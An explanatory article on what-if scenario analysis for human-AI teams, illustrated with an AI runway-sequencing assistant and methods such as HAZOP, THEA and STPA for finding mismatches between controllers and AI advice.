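# What-if scenario analysis for human-AI teams: finding failures before use

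## What a what-if scenario is and why the normal case is not enough

What-if scenario analysis is a way of finding failures in a planned system before anyone depends on it. Designers describe how the work should go, change something in that description, and trace the consequences to a result. The method suits many kinds of system, including newer ones such as the human-AI team, in which one or more people and an AI system pursue a shared goal through tasks that depend on each other.

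The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US committee's review of the research, counted older automation experiments as evidence about teams because they met the same two conditions: interdependent tasks and common goals. Researchers disagree about how much more the definition should require. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues, who also want the AI to support the shared goals actively, and Hughes and Habli, who ask whether the word "teammate" causes confusion by applying a framework built for human teams. For finding failures, dependence is the part of the definition that matters, because it lets an error on one side cause harm on the other, whether or not the AI is called a teammate.

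### The basic terms

Suppose a driver has rented a van to move a sofa across town and uses a navigation app on her phone. A scenario describes a piece of work like this one, with its participants, its starting conditions and its events in order. The nominal scenario is the one in which everything follows plan and procedure. The driver types in the address, the app works out a route and speaks the directions, and she follows them and delivers the sofa.

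An off-nominal event is a departure from the normal case. Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, include everything from small deviations that happen all the time to the catastrophic failure of a system. A missed turn and a dead phone are both off-nominal events.

A what-if scenario is the nominal scenario with one or more off-nominal events inserted, followed through to the team's response and its result. For example, the question "What if the phone loses its signal?" becomes a scenario once someone has worked out that the app keeps showing its last arrow, the driver takes the arrow for a current instruction, and the van ends up heading the wrong way down a one-way street.

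Someone also has to set the assumptions, such as whether she knows the town and whether it is dark, or the discussion wanders. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) reports that in a pilot workshop on governing AI, the organisers found that detailed assumptions and constraints for each scenario cut down on unproductive "what if" debates. They offer this only as practical advice from one workshop, but it matches the definition, since nobody can follow an event through to a result without fixed conditions.

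### Three ways for the team to fail

The van trip can go wrong because the phone's battery dies, in which case a part has broken and the driver knows it. The app may also direct her into a street that the council closed last month, which is a wrong output from a part that still runs. Or the app may give the fastest route for a car, as its maker intended, and she may follow it correctly until her three-metre-tall van meets a bridge too low for it. The app had no information about height, but she assumed that it did. This last failure is a mismatch, in which every part works as specified but the person and the AI act on different pictures of the situation.

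The same split appears where the stakes are higher. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) work through an imaginary AI that recommends runway schedule changes to an air traffic controller. They invented the system but based the situation on a real incident in December 2023, when a controller under heavy workload missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In their version, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. The AI and the controller each assess the traffic and work out where to fit the aircraft into the landing order, and the controller then uses her own plan or accepts the AI's.

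Suppose an AI recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. A blank recommendation screen would be a breakdown, and an order that puts a light aircraft too close behind a heavy one would be a wrong output. A mismatch could occur if a pilot reports low fuel by radio. The controller hears the call, but the AI doesn't receive it because it reads only radar tracks and the flight schedule. The AI places the aircraft fourth because that order delays the fewest flights, as its specification requires. The busy controller sees the aircraft in the list and assumes the AI has accounted for the low fuel.

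Foyle and Hooey staged something close to this in a simulator. Their pilots taxied with an electronic map that showed other traffic on the airport surface. Ground surveillance is known to miss some aircraft, and the map cannot show those. The experimenters sent one of these undetected aircraft across the pilot's path, and the pilot had to brake hard even though the map had displayed everything it received.

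The categories overlap. In another of their trials, the captain's head-up display, which the first officer could not see, showed a route that matched neither the taxi clearance nor the map both pilots could see. The problem began as a wrong output and became a mismatch between the two pilots; one first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. Larwood and colleagues describe similar hypothetical chains. A recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time may lead her to ignore the AI from then on, or to accept its advice without understanding it. Either can happen even when the recommended landing order is good. The three categories are therefore more useful for finding possible failures than for sorting incidents afterwards, because an analyst who looks only for broken parts and wrong answers will not think to ask what the controller believes the AI knows.

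### Why a component test misses the mismatch

A component test gives one part an input and compares the output with a specification. Testers could feed the landing-order AI recorded traffic and check the spacing and delays. An examiner could put the controller in a simulator, have a pilot report low fuel, and check that she gives the aircraft priority. The AI and the controller would both pass. But the accident can happen only when a fact reaches one of them but not the other, and one of them is wrong about what information the other has. Each test involves only one of them, so neither can reveal this failure, and testing the AI on ten times as much traffic would not help.

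NASA recognises in its software engineering guidance that hazards can arise from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them fails. Designers also have little settled knowledge to rely on. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, lists shared situation awareness, roughly a common and current understanding of what is going on, among the topics researchers have yet to explore properly.

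Research on automation gives reason to doubt that good results in normal operation carry over to abnormal conditions. The National Academies describe a "lumberjack effect", which Onnasch and colleagues reported in 2014, in which more automation improves joint performance while all is well but also increases dependence, so performance may be worse when something fails. Endsley's 2017 "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable the automation, the less likely the people overseeing it are to hold the critical information and be able to take over. If both findings apply to the tower, a trial on ordinary traffic could rank two designs in the wrong order, because the design that performs better in the trial may leave the controller less prepared for the fuel emergency.

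Foyle and Hooey report that Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, argued in 2001 that software requirements usually avoid stating what the software should not do, and that some industry standards forbid such negative requirements. The requirements that testers work from therefore describe normal behaviour well but off-nominal behaviour incompletely. Leveson held that this incompleteness had been a factor in aviation and space accidents.

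NASA's guidance similarly says that engineers often treat off-nominal behaviour as an afterthought, and it uses a grid to show why this is a problem. One axis is whether the system functions correctly, and the other is whether the requirements mention the behaviour. Harmful behaviour is a bug if it violates a requirement and a "bad surprise" if no requirement covers it. Tests derived from the requirements can find bugs but not bad surprises, because there is no requirement to check them against. The low-fuel mismatch is a bad surprise unless a requirement already states that the AI must have information about emergencies or show plainly that it does not.

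### Where the practice comes from

Chemical engineers were the first to make asking "what if?" a routine. According to the Society of Chemical Industry's article *Safety first* (2016), three people at the British company ICI met three days a week for four months in the early 1960s to study the design of a new phenol plant. They began with a critical examination of the whole process, then looked for possible deviations and their consequences. Rausand (2005), in lecture slides, dates the groundwork to 1963. This work grew into HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guidewords (prompts such as "no", "late" or "other than") to each part of a process. Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, describes the aim as identifying deviations from the design intent.

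ICI kept the technique in-house for about a decade. The first outside courses came in 1974, shortly after the disaster at the Nypro plant in Flixborough, England, and SCI records that the first one was fully booked. ICI and the chemical industry's trade association published a guide in 1977.

Scenario-based design came from human-computer interaction. In the 1990s John Carroll and others had designers write short stories about people using a system that did not exist yet, then use the stories to work out what the system should do. The stories started from people with goals and habits, whereas a HAZOP team had started from pipes and valves. A human-AI team needs both starting points, because its process depends partly on what a person is thinking.

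In aviation and software, off-nominal testing grew out of concern about how systems were evaluated. Foyle and Hooey had met a system engineer whose tests seemed meant mainly to show a new system's benefits, and who feared that unexpected events would contaminate the normal data. They had also met designers of alerting systems who sounded the alert in all or nearly all trials, leaving very little normal use for it to interrupt. Foyle and Hooey responded by mixing normal and disrupted trials in one simulator study. They also cite a 2002 paper for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari warn of a mismatch between the functions a designer specifies, the procedures followed where the system is used, and the user's own idea of what the system does.

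### Designing for work that nobody does yet

A HAZOP team can find someone who has run a similar plant, but even experienced controllers have never worked with the landing-order AI. This is the envisioned-world problem. The system does not exist yet, so nobody can report how it fails, and introducing it will change the work that controllers know. A controller who builds the landing order herself knows why each aircraft has its place. Once the AI proposes the order, she has to check the AI's reasoning instead, and her existing skill may only partly prepare her for that.

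*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examines a future in which aircraft choose their own routes and controllers step in only for exceptional situations. Dekker and Woods noted that such arrangements "exist nowhere in the world", but they chose not to wait for a finished specification because the chance to influence a design shrinks as development goes on. They argued that an early study can still be valid if its problems represent the real weak points of the future system and the people who solve them have real expertise.

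The researchers wrote "future incidents", failures or near misses that could happen if the new system worked as its planners proposed. They gathered four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot in front of a static picture of a future radar screen and prepared them with faked pages from future handbooks. In the scenario, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic lost its radio and altitude reporting. A controller proposed taking all incoming aircraft under direct control at once. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble". The group moved on to weaker and weaker measures, agreed on none of them, and ended with an option that left the controllers with no control over the situation.

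When faced with the incident, the participants found it hard to justify intervening early, but if they waited, the intervention was hard to carry out. In theory, the new job had seemed easy, since it meant waiting for enough evidence and then deciding how to intervene. Dekker and Woods also anticipated this mismatch, imagining incidents in which all the knowledge needed to solve the problem is somewhere in the system but nobody puts it together in time.

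The study was small, and its designers deliberately set no hard time limit, so it cannot show how fast controllers would decide or how often they would fail. Its finding is still fairly strong for such a modest study. The job contained a dilemma that the planners' description had hidden, and practitioners ran into it before anyone had built the system.

Woods and Dekker returned to the problem in 2000 and described four difficulties. People predict different outcomes for the same change. Each prediction is vague about much of the actual work and may contradict existing research, and its advocates are too confident that the predicted effects, and only those, will follow. A what-if scenario mostly helps with the vagueness, because whoever writes it has to specify what the AI displays, what the controller does next and how long she has.

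### The steps of the procedure

Designers first describe the normal case, for instance in an operations sequence diagram, a chart showing in time order what each person and machine senses, decides, does and passes on. They then derive what-if scenarios from it, either with guidewords, as in HAZOP, or with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for commands and decisions that become unsafe in a particular context. Domain experts, who do the work or have done it, add cases that no list of prompts would suggest. This usually produces more scenarios than anyone can pursue, so the designers choose some and record their choices and reasons. For each chosen scenario, they compare the time available before harm with the time the team needs to detect, understand, decide and act. They then test some of the scenarios in a human-in-the-loop simulation, where real operators work with the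 system or a prototype of it. How far to trust the results depends on what people do with AI advice when time is short or the advice is wrong, and on how well the failures that analysts predict match the ones that later occur.

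## Describing the normal case step by step

HAIKU, a European research project, is developing a system much like the landing-order AI. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes this Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which orders arriving and departing aircraft at single-runway airports. ISA shows each aircraft's place in the order on the aircraft's electronic strip, a small label with flight details on the tower controller's screen. When conditions change, ISA recalculates the order, and the controller can ask for the reason.

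In the example, a Ryanair flight (RYR) is due to land first, a KLM flight to take off second and a British Airways flight (BAW) to land third. BAW then speeds up more than expected, leaving too little time for KLM to take off before it lands. ISA therefore moves BAW to second place, and KLM has to wait.

That summary is accurate but gives an analyst very little to question. It leaves out how the controller learns that the order has changed and what else she is doing then. A nominal scenario meant for finding failures needs to specify, for every step, who acts, what information passes, how long the step takes and what must be true for it to work.

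BAW's change of speed upsets the planned order. Kirwan and colleagues count the reordering as part of nominal operations, although the speed change may look like an off-nominal event. This seems right, because ISA exists to reorder traffic, and a normal case without reordering would leave out most of what it does.

### From a general description to one path

In the NASA guide *Field Guide for Designing Human Interaction With Intelligent Systems*, Thronesbery and Malin (1998) describe methods they used for software that supported Space Shuttle flight controllers. They distinguish a task description from a scenario. The task description is general and covers the users, their tools, the information they need and how they share work with the intelligent system. A scenario is a single path through the task, in which each piece of data has one value and each decision goes one way. For ISA, the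 task description would mention that controllers may accept or reject the order, and the scenario would have the controller accept it.

Thronesbery and Malin's guide describes several levels of scenario. A generic scenario is about half a page of narrative on how the software will help. A nominal scenario lists the events in a common situation in time order. Failure and off-nominal scenarios follow, then variations on normal work, such as checking the Shuttle's robotic arm when it has no payload to grip. Integration scenarios come last and test whether the new system fits the surrounding software and the operator's other duties. They particularly warn against a system that needs the most attention when its operator is already busy.

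They advise designers to leave off-nominal scenarios until a prototype has proved useful in nominal ones. This makes sense for a team writing software, whose first prototype cannot yet handle errors. The advice is less suitable for finding failures, since Dekker and Woods found a serious problem without any prototype. A team can start questioning a nominal scenario as soon as it is written down.

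The writer first has to decide where the scenario starts and ends and who is in it. The ISA scenario could start when all three aircraft have strips, end when KLM takes off, and include the tower controller, ISA and the three crews. This leaves out the approach controller, who handles arrivals before the tower does. If she asked BAW to speed up, the scenario cannot show that she knew about the change before ISA did. The writer may still leave her out, but should record the choice so that others can challenge it.

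### The ISA sequence as a table

The table below expands the example. The order of events and the changes on the strips come from Kirwan and colleagues. The durations are invented, and the radio calls and assumptions are a plausible reconstruction. One controller works throughout in daylight and has been at her position long enough to know the traffic.

| Step | Who acts, and how | Information passed | Time (invented) | Assumption |
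|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ISA calculates the order RYR, KLM, BAW | Numbers on the strips, to the controller | 1 s | Every aircraft that will use the runway has a strip |
| 2 | The controller reads the order and clears RYR to land | Clearance, to the RYR crew | 8 s | She agrees with the order and the crew hears her |
| 3 | BAW speeds up | Radar track, to ISA | 5 s | Radar updates arrive without gaps and BAW keeps its new speed |
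| 4 | ISA finds the gap too short for KLM and moves BAW to second place | None yet | 1 s | ISA's estimate of the time KLM needs is right for this crew |
| 5 | ISA changes the numbers and adds arrows to the strips | New order, to the controller | 1 s | The connection between ISA and the screen works |
| 6 | The controller notices the change and checks it | ISA's explanation, if she asks for it | 7 s | She is looking at the strips and has time to think |
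| 7 | The controller tells KLM to wait | Instruction, to the KLM crew | 8 s | KLM has not entered the runway and the radio channel is free |
| 8 | RYR leaves the runway and the controller clears BAW to land | Clearance, to the BAW crew | 40 s | RYR does not stop or miss its exit |
| 9 | BAW lands and leaves the runway, and the controller clears KLM to take off | Clearance, to the KLM crew | 90 s | No other aircraft has joined the queue |

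Steps 5 and 6 are separate, rather than combined as "ISA informs the controller", because the screen can change without the controller noticing. Kirwan and colleagues report that some participants in the first validation exercise missed the arrows that marked a new sequence.

The information column also has a gap. At step 7 the controller speaks to KLM, but the table shows no information going from her to ISA. If she had decided to send KLM first, ISA might have kept showing the order she had abandoned. The designers have to decide whether she tells ISA what she has done or ISA infers it from the movement of the aircraft.

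Even invented times are useful at this stage because they give a working controller something to correct. She might object that seven seconds is far too long for a glance at a strip, or far too short when two pilots are calling. The times here add up to 22 seconds from when BAW starts to speed up to the end of the call to KLM.

How much detail to include is a matter of judgement, but a step is probably detailed enough once someone can point to a condition that might not hold. Thronesbery and Malin warn against assuming that the most exhaustive analysis will be the most useful. They expect any description of work with innovative software to be inaccurate at first, and they prefer a short version that designers revise after each prototype.

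### Choosing a format

A plain narrative is the quickest format to write, and a controller can correct it without training. It suits the first meeting, when people still disagree about what the system is for. But prose puts one event after another, which hides things that happen at the same time, and a fluent writer can leave out a step without noticing.

An operations sequence diagram fixes the first of these problems by putting the person and the AI on a common timeline. Kirwan and colleagues use it as a "blueprint" and say that it can reveal where the two are "out of synch". In the ISA sequence this happens after step 4, when ISA has BAW in second place but the controller still has KLM there. With the invented times, the difference lasts up to eight seconds. The diagram is the natural choice when the order and timing of messages matter. It takes some effort, but the whole approach is fairly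 quick. Each of Kirwan and colleagues' analyses typically took one to five days, plus preparation.

Larwood and colleagues use a swimlane chart, in which each party's actions have their own lane. They divide the actions in each lane into observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting, the four steps of the OODA loop developed by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. The person and the machine each repeat their own loop, possibly at very different speeds. An arrow between the lanes marks each point where one affects the other. The arrow always ends at an "observe" action, so the analyst has to ask whether the receiver took in the message. Larwood and colleagues then examine each arrow for possible failures.

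The chart is most useful when the two parties have different sources of information. ISA receives radar tracks, while the controller has the strips, the radio and the view from the window. The chart shows a pilot's low-fuel call entering her lane but never reaching ISA's, so the analyst can see the mismatch before anyone asks about fuel. The chart is less helpful for judging duration unless the analyst adds times. Its four stages may also make an experienced controller's thinking look more orderly than it is.

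The designer also needs to know when each step is valid, which a sequence of steps does not show. PRODEC, the method in *The machine as a partner*, therefore uses two kinds of scenario. The procedural kind is a chart of tasks based on experts' accounts of their work. The declarative kind lists the functions that people and machines perform, each with a role, a context in which it is valid and the resources it needs. A letter carrier's role, for example, is delivering letters. The context covers working hours and a known neighbourhood, and the resources include a bag, a bicycle and the ability to match an address to a house. For ISA's function of fitting a departure between two arrivals, the context would be one runway, current radar data and a strip for every aircraft, and outside that context a correct calculation may produce a bad order.

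In PRODEC, designers analyse the tasks, identify functions, build a prototype, run simulations, observe what people do, then revise the analysis and repeat the cycle. In MOHICAN, a project on a virtual assistant for fighter pilots, the team identified 21 functions and ran five rounds of simulation with three pilots. The cycle takes far more work than drawing a diagram and makes sense mainly for a team that already intends to build and test several versions. A trial with three pilots can show that the cycle uncovers missing functions, but not that it uncovers more of them than a method that takes less work.

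Interdependence analysis starts from a different concern, which is who could help whom. Johnson et al., in *Coactive Design*, begin with an ordinary breakdown of a task and list the capacities each part requires. They then add columns for a performer and for one or more supporting team members, and repeat these columns with the roles exchanged. Colours rate each party, but their meaning depends on the column:

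| Colour | Performer | Supporting team member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help for the task to succeed |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

At step 4 of the ISA sequence, an analyst might rate ISA yellow as performer, because its estimate of KLM's take-off time could be wrong for a slow crew. The analyst might rate the controller yellow as supporter, because she can see whether KLM is ready. The designers would then have to make that support possible. In the terms of Johnson et al., she needs to be able to see the estimate (observability), predict roughly when ISA will reorder traffic (predictability) and correct it (directability).

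Johnson et al. used the method in a 56-hour virtual robotics contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. Their team won with 52 completed tasks, and the runner-up completed 39. The result shows that the method can guide a demanding design, but not how much of the win was due to the method rather than the team's skill. Robot designers have kept using it. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) charts how an operator and a humanoid robot depend on each other when opening a door, and Coactive Design also motivated the operator interfaces in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). For ISA, the method would be useful where the controller and the AI could both do part of a step, but hardly useful for a radio call that only she can make.

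### Work as imagined and work as done

A description in any of these formats can be neat but false. Human factors specialists distinguish work as imagined, which is what procedures and designers describe, from work as done, which is what people actually do. *The machine as a partner* makes a similar distinction between the prescribed task and the activity performed.

The two differ partly because people leave out what seems too ordinary to mention. Thronesbery and Malin give the example of users who always copy certain figures onto a scratch pad because they will need them later. Other users may not realise that they hold their fingers against the screen to keep their place while comparing data. An observer would see this, but no manual would include it and it might not come up in an interview. Suppose a tower controller drags a strip slightly out of line to remind herself that its crew is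 slow. If ISA rearranges the strips, her reminder disappears, and the designers will not know they removed it.

Thronesbery and Malin build a scenario in three passes. The designer first watches the work with few interruptions and writes a rough account. The user then goes through it slowly and answers detailed questions, with manuals to fill the gaps. In the last pass, users and specialists check the details, ideally by watching the scenario unfold on simulated data and comparing it with recordings of real operations. They also recommend consulting several users, because any one user may have unusual habits or know only part of a shared task.

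In MOHICAN, the researchers drew a new process chart for each pilot after each simulation and compared it with the prescribed tasks. The first round showed that pilots needed a reminder of the safe altitude and heading. The original analysis did not include this function, and the team added it to the next version of the assistant.

The envisioned-world problem limits what observation can show about ISA. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) starts from the existing system and its tasks, and says that an entirely new system may require changes to the method. A description of how controllers work in today's tower is therefore only a first draft of how they will work with ISA. The designers have to revise the description to include the AI, then watch controllers use a mock-up and correct the description again.

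### How a tidy description hides later questions

A designer could reduce the ISA table to three lines: BAW speeds up, ISA updates the order and the controller follows it. This summary would be accurate, but it would omit the strips, the connection to the screen and the controller's attention, leaving readers no reason to ask about them. Each event that Kirwan and colleagues went on to examine, including unannounced flying-school traffic, a lost connection and a change of controller, contradicts something stated in the full table.

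Some assumptions apply to a whole project. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024), about adaptive assistance for en-route air traffic controllers, assumes that reliable AI assistants will be available for both routine and complex tasks. The project states this assumption, which is reasonable for early research on when such assistants should step in. But a what-if analysis that kept it would leave out cases where an assistant gives bad advice.

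A nominal scenario can also make incoming data seem tidier than it is. DESSY, a program for monitoring the Shuttle's robotic arm, received position data from orbit. Thronesbery and Malin describe a scenario in which the signal drops out for a few minutes while the arm moves, so the arm seems to jump from one position to another. Such gaps were uncommon, but the scenario helped the developers make the program more robust to them. A nominal scenario that began with "the arm moves" would have given the developers no reason to consider gaps in the data.

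Leaving out rare actions can cause the same damage. In the robotics contest, the operator used a virtual arm on the screen for 99% of arm commands in the hose task, so a simplified description of normal operation would probably have mentioned only that method. Johnson et al. also kept the slower option of controlling each joint separately, and they report that they would have failed three of the five runs without it.

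## Deriving what-if scenarios from the normal case

After writing down the normal case, analysts have to decide what to change in it. They have two main ways to do this systematically. They can apply a set of prompts to each step of the description, or they can start from a model of who controls what and ask which commands would be dangerous.

Both approaches can start from the moment in the ISA sequence when the AI updates the order and the controller sees it. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes this moment in a later prototype for Alicante Airport in Spain. The sequence numbers on the strips blink, a magenta box and an arrow mark BAW's move to second place, and a short message gives the reason, such as "BAW412 approaching too fast". The controller accepts or rejects the new order by carrying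 on with her work. If she lets BAW land first, she accepts it. If she clicks on KLM and clears it for take-off, ISA moves KLM back to second place. If she does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the strips.

A controller who looks out of the window for fifteen seconds may therefore look back after the order has changed and stopped blinking.

### Guidewords for each step

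A HAZOP team states what a step should achieve, combines that intention with a guideword and asks whether the resulting deviation could happen. If it could, the team records the possible causes, the effects and any existing protection, and proposes a change where the protection is too weak. The team then moves to the next guideword.

The original guidewords suited pipes, where "more" could mean too much flow and "reverse" could mean flow in the wrong direction. Guidewords need other interpretations when applied to messages and decisions. SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems, has five guidewords. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapted them for a two-armed robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. "Omission" means the robot fails to do something it should, and "commission" means it acts without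 a valid trigger. "Early" and "late" concern timing, either by the clock or relative to other events. "Value" covers wrong data or a wrong physical output, such as too much force.

The intention at the ISA step might be that the strips show BAW second and KLM third within one second, and that the controller knows it. The table below applies seven HAZOP guidewords to this intention, with entries invented for illustration.

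| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The strips do not change | The connection to the screen has dropped | The controller clears KLM into a gap that is too short |
| Late | The strips change after she has cleared KLM | Radar data arrive with a delay | She has to cancel a take-off |
| Early | ISA moves BAW up because of a brief burst of speed | The estimate reacts to a single radar update | KLM waits for no reason |
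| More | The order changes several times in a minute | The gap in front of BAW hovers around ISA's limit | She stops reading the numbers |
| Part of | The numbers change but no reason appears | The software that writes explanations has failed | She has to work out the reason herself |
| As well as | Another strip blinks at the same time | A further aircraft joins the queue | She deals with the less urgent change first |
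| Other than | The strips show a wrong order | ISA misjudges BAW's arrival in unusual wind | KLM waits although it had room to go |

The lost connection would probably come up in any discussion of the screen. The order that keeps changing is easier to overlook, because each change could be correct on its own.

Applying seven guidewords to all nine steps of the ISA sequence would produce 63 rows, and many would add nothing. Stefanakos and colleagues found that "early" and "late" did not describe separate hazards when a step was a purely logical decision, because a premature decision appears as a wrong or missing one. They marked these guidewords as not applicable at such steps. This takes longer than skipping them, but it lets later readers see what the team considered.

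HAIKU held a HAZOP session on ISA with air traffic controllers. According to Stroeve and colleagues, the session covered normal use, shift handovers and go-arounds, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. It produced recommendations for the screen and for training, so that controllers would understand ISA and its limitations. The team had already drawn an operations sequence diagram, which gave no feedback on the design by itself but supplied the steps to question in the HAZOP.

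The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) is similar to HAZOP but quicker. A facilitator takes a group through broad headings, such as equipment failure and human error, and the group asks what-if questions about a whole system or a large part of it. For ISA, someone might soon ask "What if the controller misses a change in the order?" The group would be less likely to think to ask about the ten-second limit on the blinking, because SWIFT doesn't require them to go through the step in detail. SWIFT makes most sense early, when the design isn't detailed enough for a HAZOP.

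### Questions about the person and the AI

Guidewords help an analyst find a missed change but do little to explain why a person would miss it. *THEA*, by Fields, Harrison and Wright, addresses this with a questionnaire of 18 questions for designers. It treats human action as a cycle in which a person forms a goal, plans how to reach it, acts, and then perceives and interprets the result. Each question is about a part of this cycle, and an unfavourable answer points to a likely error. Beside each question, the analyst writes down the issue, its consequences and any design ideas.

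One question is whether the user can perceive changes, including those the system makes by itself. With ISA, the controller can perceive a change for the first ten seconds. After that, she has to notice that a number differs from the one she remembers. Another question is whether the task requires monitoring. Fields and colleagues warn that attention easily drifts away from monitoring, so people miss changes that should have prompted them to start a new task.

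Another THEA question is whether the correct reading of a display depends on the system's current mode. On BAW's strip, a blinking "2" is a proposal, but a steady "2" looks like the agreed order even if the controller has never seen it. A colleague who glances at her screen could reasonably think she had made a decision she does not know about.

The technique also includes error keywords, such as omission, substitution and repetition, which work much like guidewords. Asking every question about every goal is slow and repetitive, so Fields and colleagues suggest asking the questions about the whole scenario and examining in detail only the places where a problem appears. They do not estimate how likely an error is.

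They also show how a change in someone's job can suggest a scenario. In one of their examples, designers were cutting a flight crew from three to two and giving the remaining pilots more computer support. Fields and colleagues chose an emergency with a fire in one engine and a failure in another, because the missing flight engineer would have been especially important in it. When they put the two pilots' actions on a timeline, they found one pilot trying to restart an engine for more thrust while the other was shutting engines down. The same reasoning would suggest scenarios for ISA in which controllers today depend on having built the order themselves.

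Larwood and colleagues offer two sets of questions, which they call lenses, for any point where an AI passes information to a person. The human-intent lens covers whether the person uses the output as its designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or stops using it. The machine-behaviour lens covers six properties of the output. The right-hand column below gives an invented version of each question for ISA.

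| Property | General question | Question for ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output for inputs of a given kind? | How often is the arrival estimate good enough in real traffic? |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Does ISA regularly allow too little time for one type of aircraft? |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Would the same traffic always produce the same order? |
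| Stability | How far does the output move after a small change in input? | Can a tiny change in BAW's speed swap BAW and KLM? |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle doubtful inputs and report its own confidence? | Does a doubtful estimate look different on the strip? |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at and just beyond the edge of the conditions the system was designed for? | What order does ISA give when a military aircraft arrives at an unusual speed? |

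The accuracy question is serious for ISA. Stroeve and colleagues report that its arrival-time model learned from about 1,000 hours of training simulations for Alicante, with roughly 10,000 landings and as many departures. That is a fair amount of traffic, but it is simulated. Larwood and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy on the training data with accuracy on data from the place of use, and real wind at Alicante would be an obvious check.

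After finding a failure, Larwood and colleagues trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects on the controller. An order that keeps changing might come from instability or from data at the edge of what the system can handle. Other parts of the system can lessen or worsen the failure before it reaches the controller. They mention hysteresis, in which a system needs a larger change to switch back than it needed to switch. For example, ISA might move BAW up when the gap falls below 80 seconds and move it down again only when the gap exceeds 95 (both numbers are invented). The order would then be steadier, but a wrong order could stay on the screen longer, so this remedy needs its own what-if.

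### Starting from who controls what

STPA, which Leveson developed, searches in the opposite direction. Thomas (2024) sets out its four steps in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. First, the analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw a control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Third, they look for unsafe control actions. Fourth, they work out scenarios that would explain each unsafe action.

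For ISA, the loss might be a collision, and the hazard might be two aircraft using the runway too close together. The tower controller commands the crews, and the crews control the aircraft. She gets information back through the window, the radio and the strips. ISA's new order is advice, so in the diagram it belongs with the information she receives. But if controllers nearly always follow it, the advice works almost like a command, and the designers should treat a bad order as an unsafe control action in its own right.

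STPA recognises four ways for a control action to be unsafe. Someone can fail to give a necessary command, give a dangerous one, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Thomas writes each case in a fixed form that names the source, the type, the action and the context. One of his examples has a car's computer shifting into park while the car is moving. Applied to KLM's take-off clearance, the four types could give:

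- The controller does not clear KLM for take-off when it is already on the runway and BAW is approaching.
- The controller clears KLM for take-off when BAW is too close.
- The controller clears KLM for take-off too late, after most of the gap in front of BAW has gone.
- The controller leaves KLM's clearance in force too long, after BAW has sped up and before KLM has started to roll.

The context does most of the work here. A take-off clearance is neither safe nor unsafe until someone specifies where BAW is.

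The last step is to work out why anybody would do these things. Thomas explains it with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on arrival. During the descent its legs deployed as planned, and the sensors in its feet picked up vibration that was within the design specification. The sensors sent a brief signal to the computer as required, and the computer shut down the engines as specified. The lander hit the surface at about 80 kilometres per hour. According to Thomas, the software lacked a requirement to prevent engine shutdown without an active landing signal, and the safety assessment missed this because it relied on methods for finding failed parts.

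His formal version of the step gives four places to look for an explanation. The table applies it to the controller who clears KLM when BAW is too close, again with invented examples.

| Where the problem lies | General form | Example at the tower |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The information is right, but the decision-maker gives the unsafe command | The strips show BAW second, but the controller missed the blinking and believes KLM is next |
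| The information | The information fails to show the real situation | The connection has dropped, so the strips still show KLM second |
| The delivery of the command | Nobody gives the command, but it arrives anyway | KLM's crew mistakes another aircraft's clearance for its own |
| The process under control | No command arrives, but the process behaves as if one had | KLM's crew sees a gap and starts its take-off without a clearance |

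Each row is only an outline, and the analyst fills it in by asking "why?" again. If the controller has a wrong belief about the order, Thomas asks how she came to have it. She may never have updated an earlier belief, or she may have updated it wrongly or too late. Each answer suggests a different repair. He recommends asking people who know the system, and reports that on one real project they supplied such causes in under 15 minutes. For more demanding projects, he adds a general model of a decision-maker, with its responsibilities, beliefs, rules and inputs, so the analyst can check each in turn.

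Thomas also looks for remedies while the scenarios are still broad. In the ISA case, designers might keep the magenta box on the strip until the controller acknowledges the change. This would deal with the missed blinking but give an already busy controller one more task.

### The same step, two sets of results

HAIKU applied HAZOP and SHELL to ISA but not STPA, so the three methods can't be compared on ISA. The two invented analyses above still show how the approaches differ. The lost connection appears in both, and an analyst using STPA would find the wrong arrival estimate if the error made a gap look longer than it was. The missing explanation and the second blinking strip appear only in the guideword table. An analyst using STPA would find them only by tracing an unsafe clearance back to them. The KLM crew acting on another aircraft's clearance appears only in the STPA, because the guidewords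 were applied to a different step. A HAZOP of the radio calls would probably find it too.

Every STPA scenario comes with the hazard it could cause, whereas a guideword first produces a deviation, and the team still has to work out whether it matters. However, if the analysts count only collisions as losses, STPA will miss a KLM flight that waits for no reason. To catch it, they would have to list delay or excessive workload as a loss before they started.

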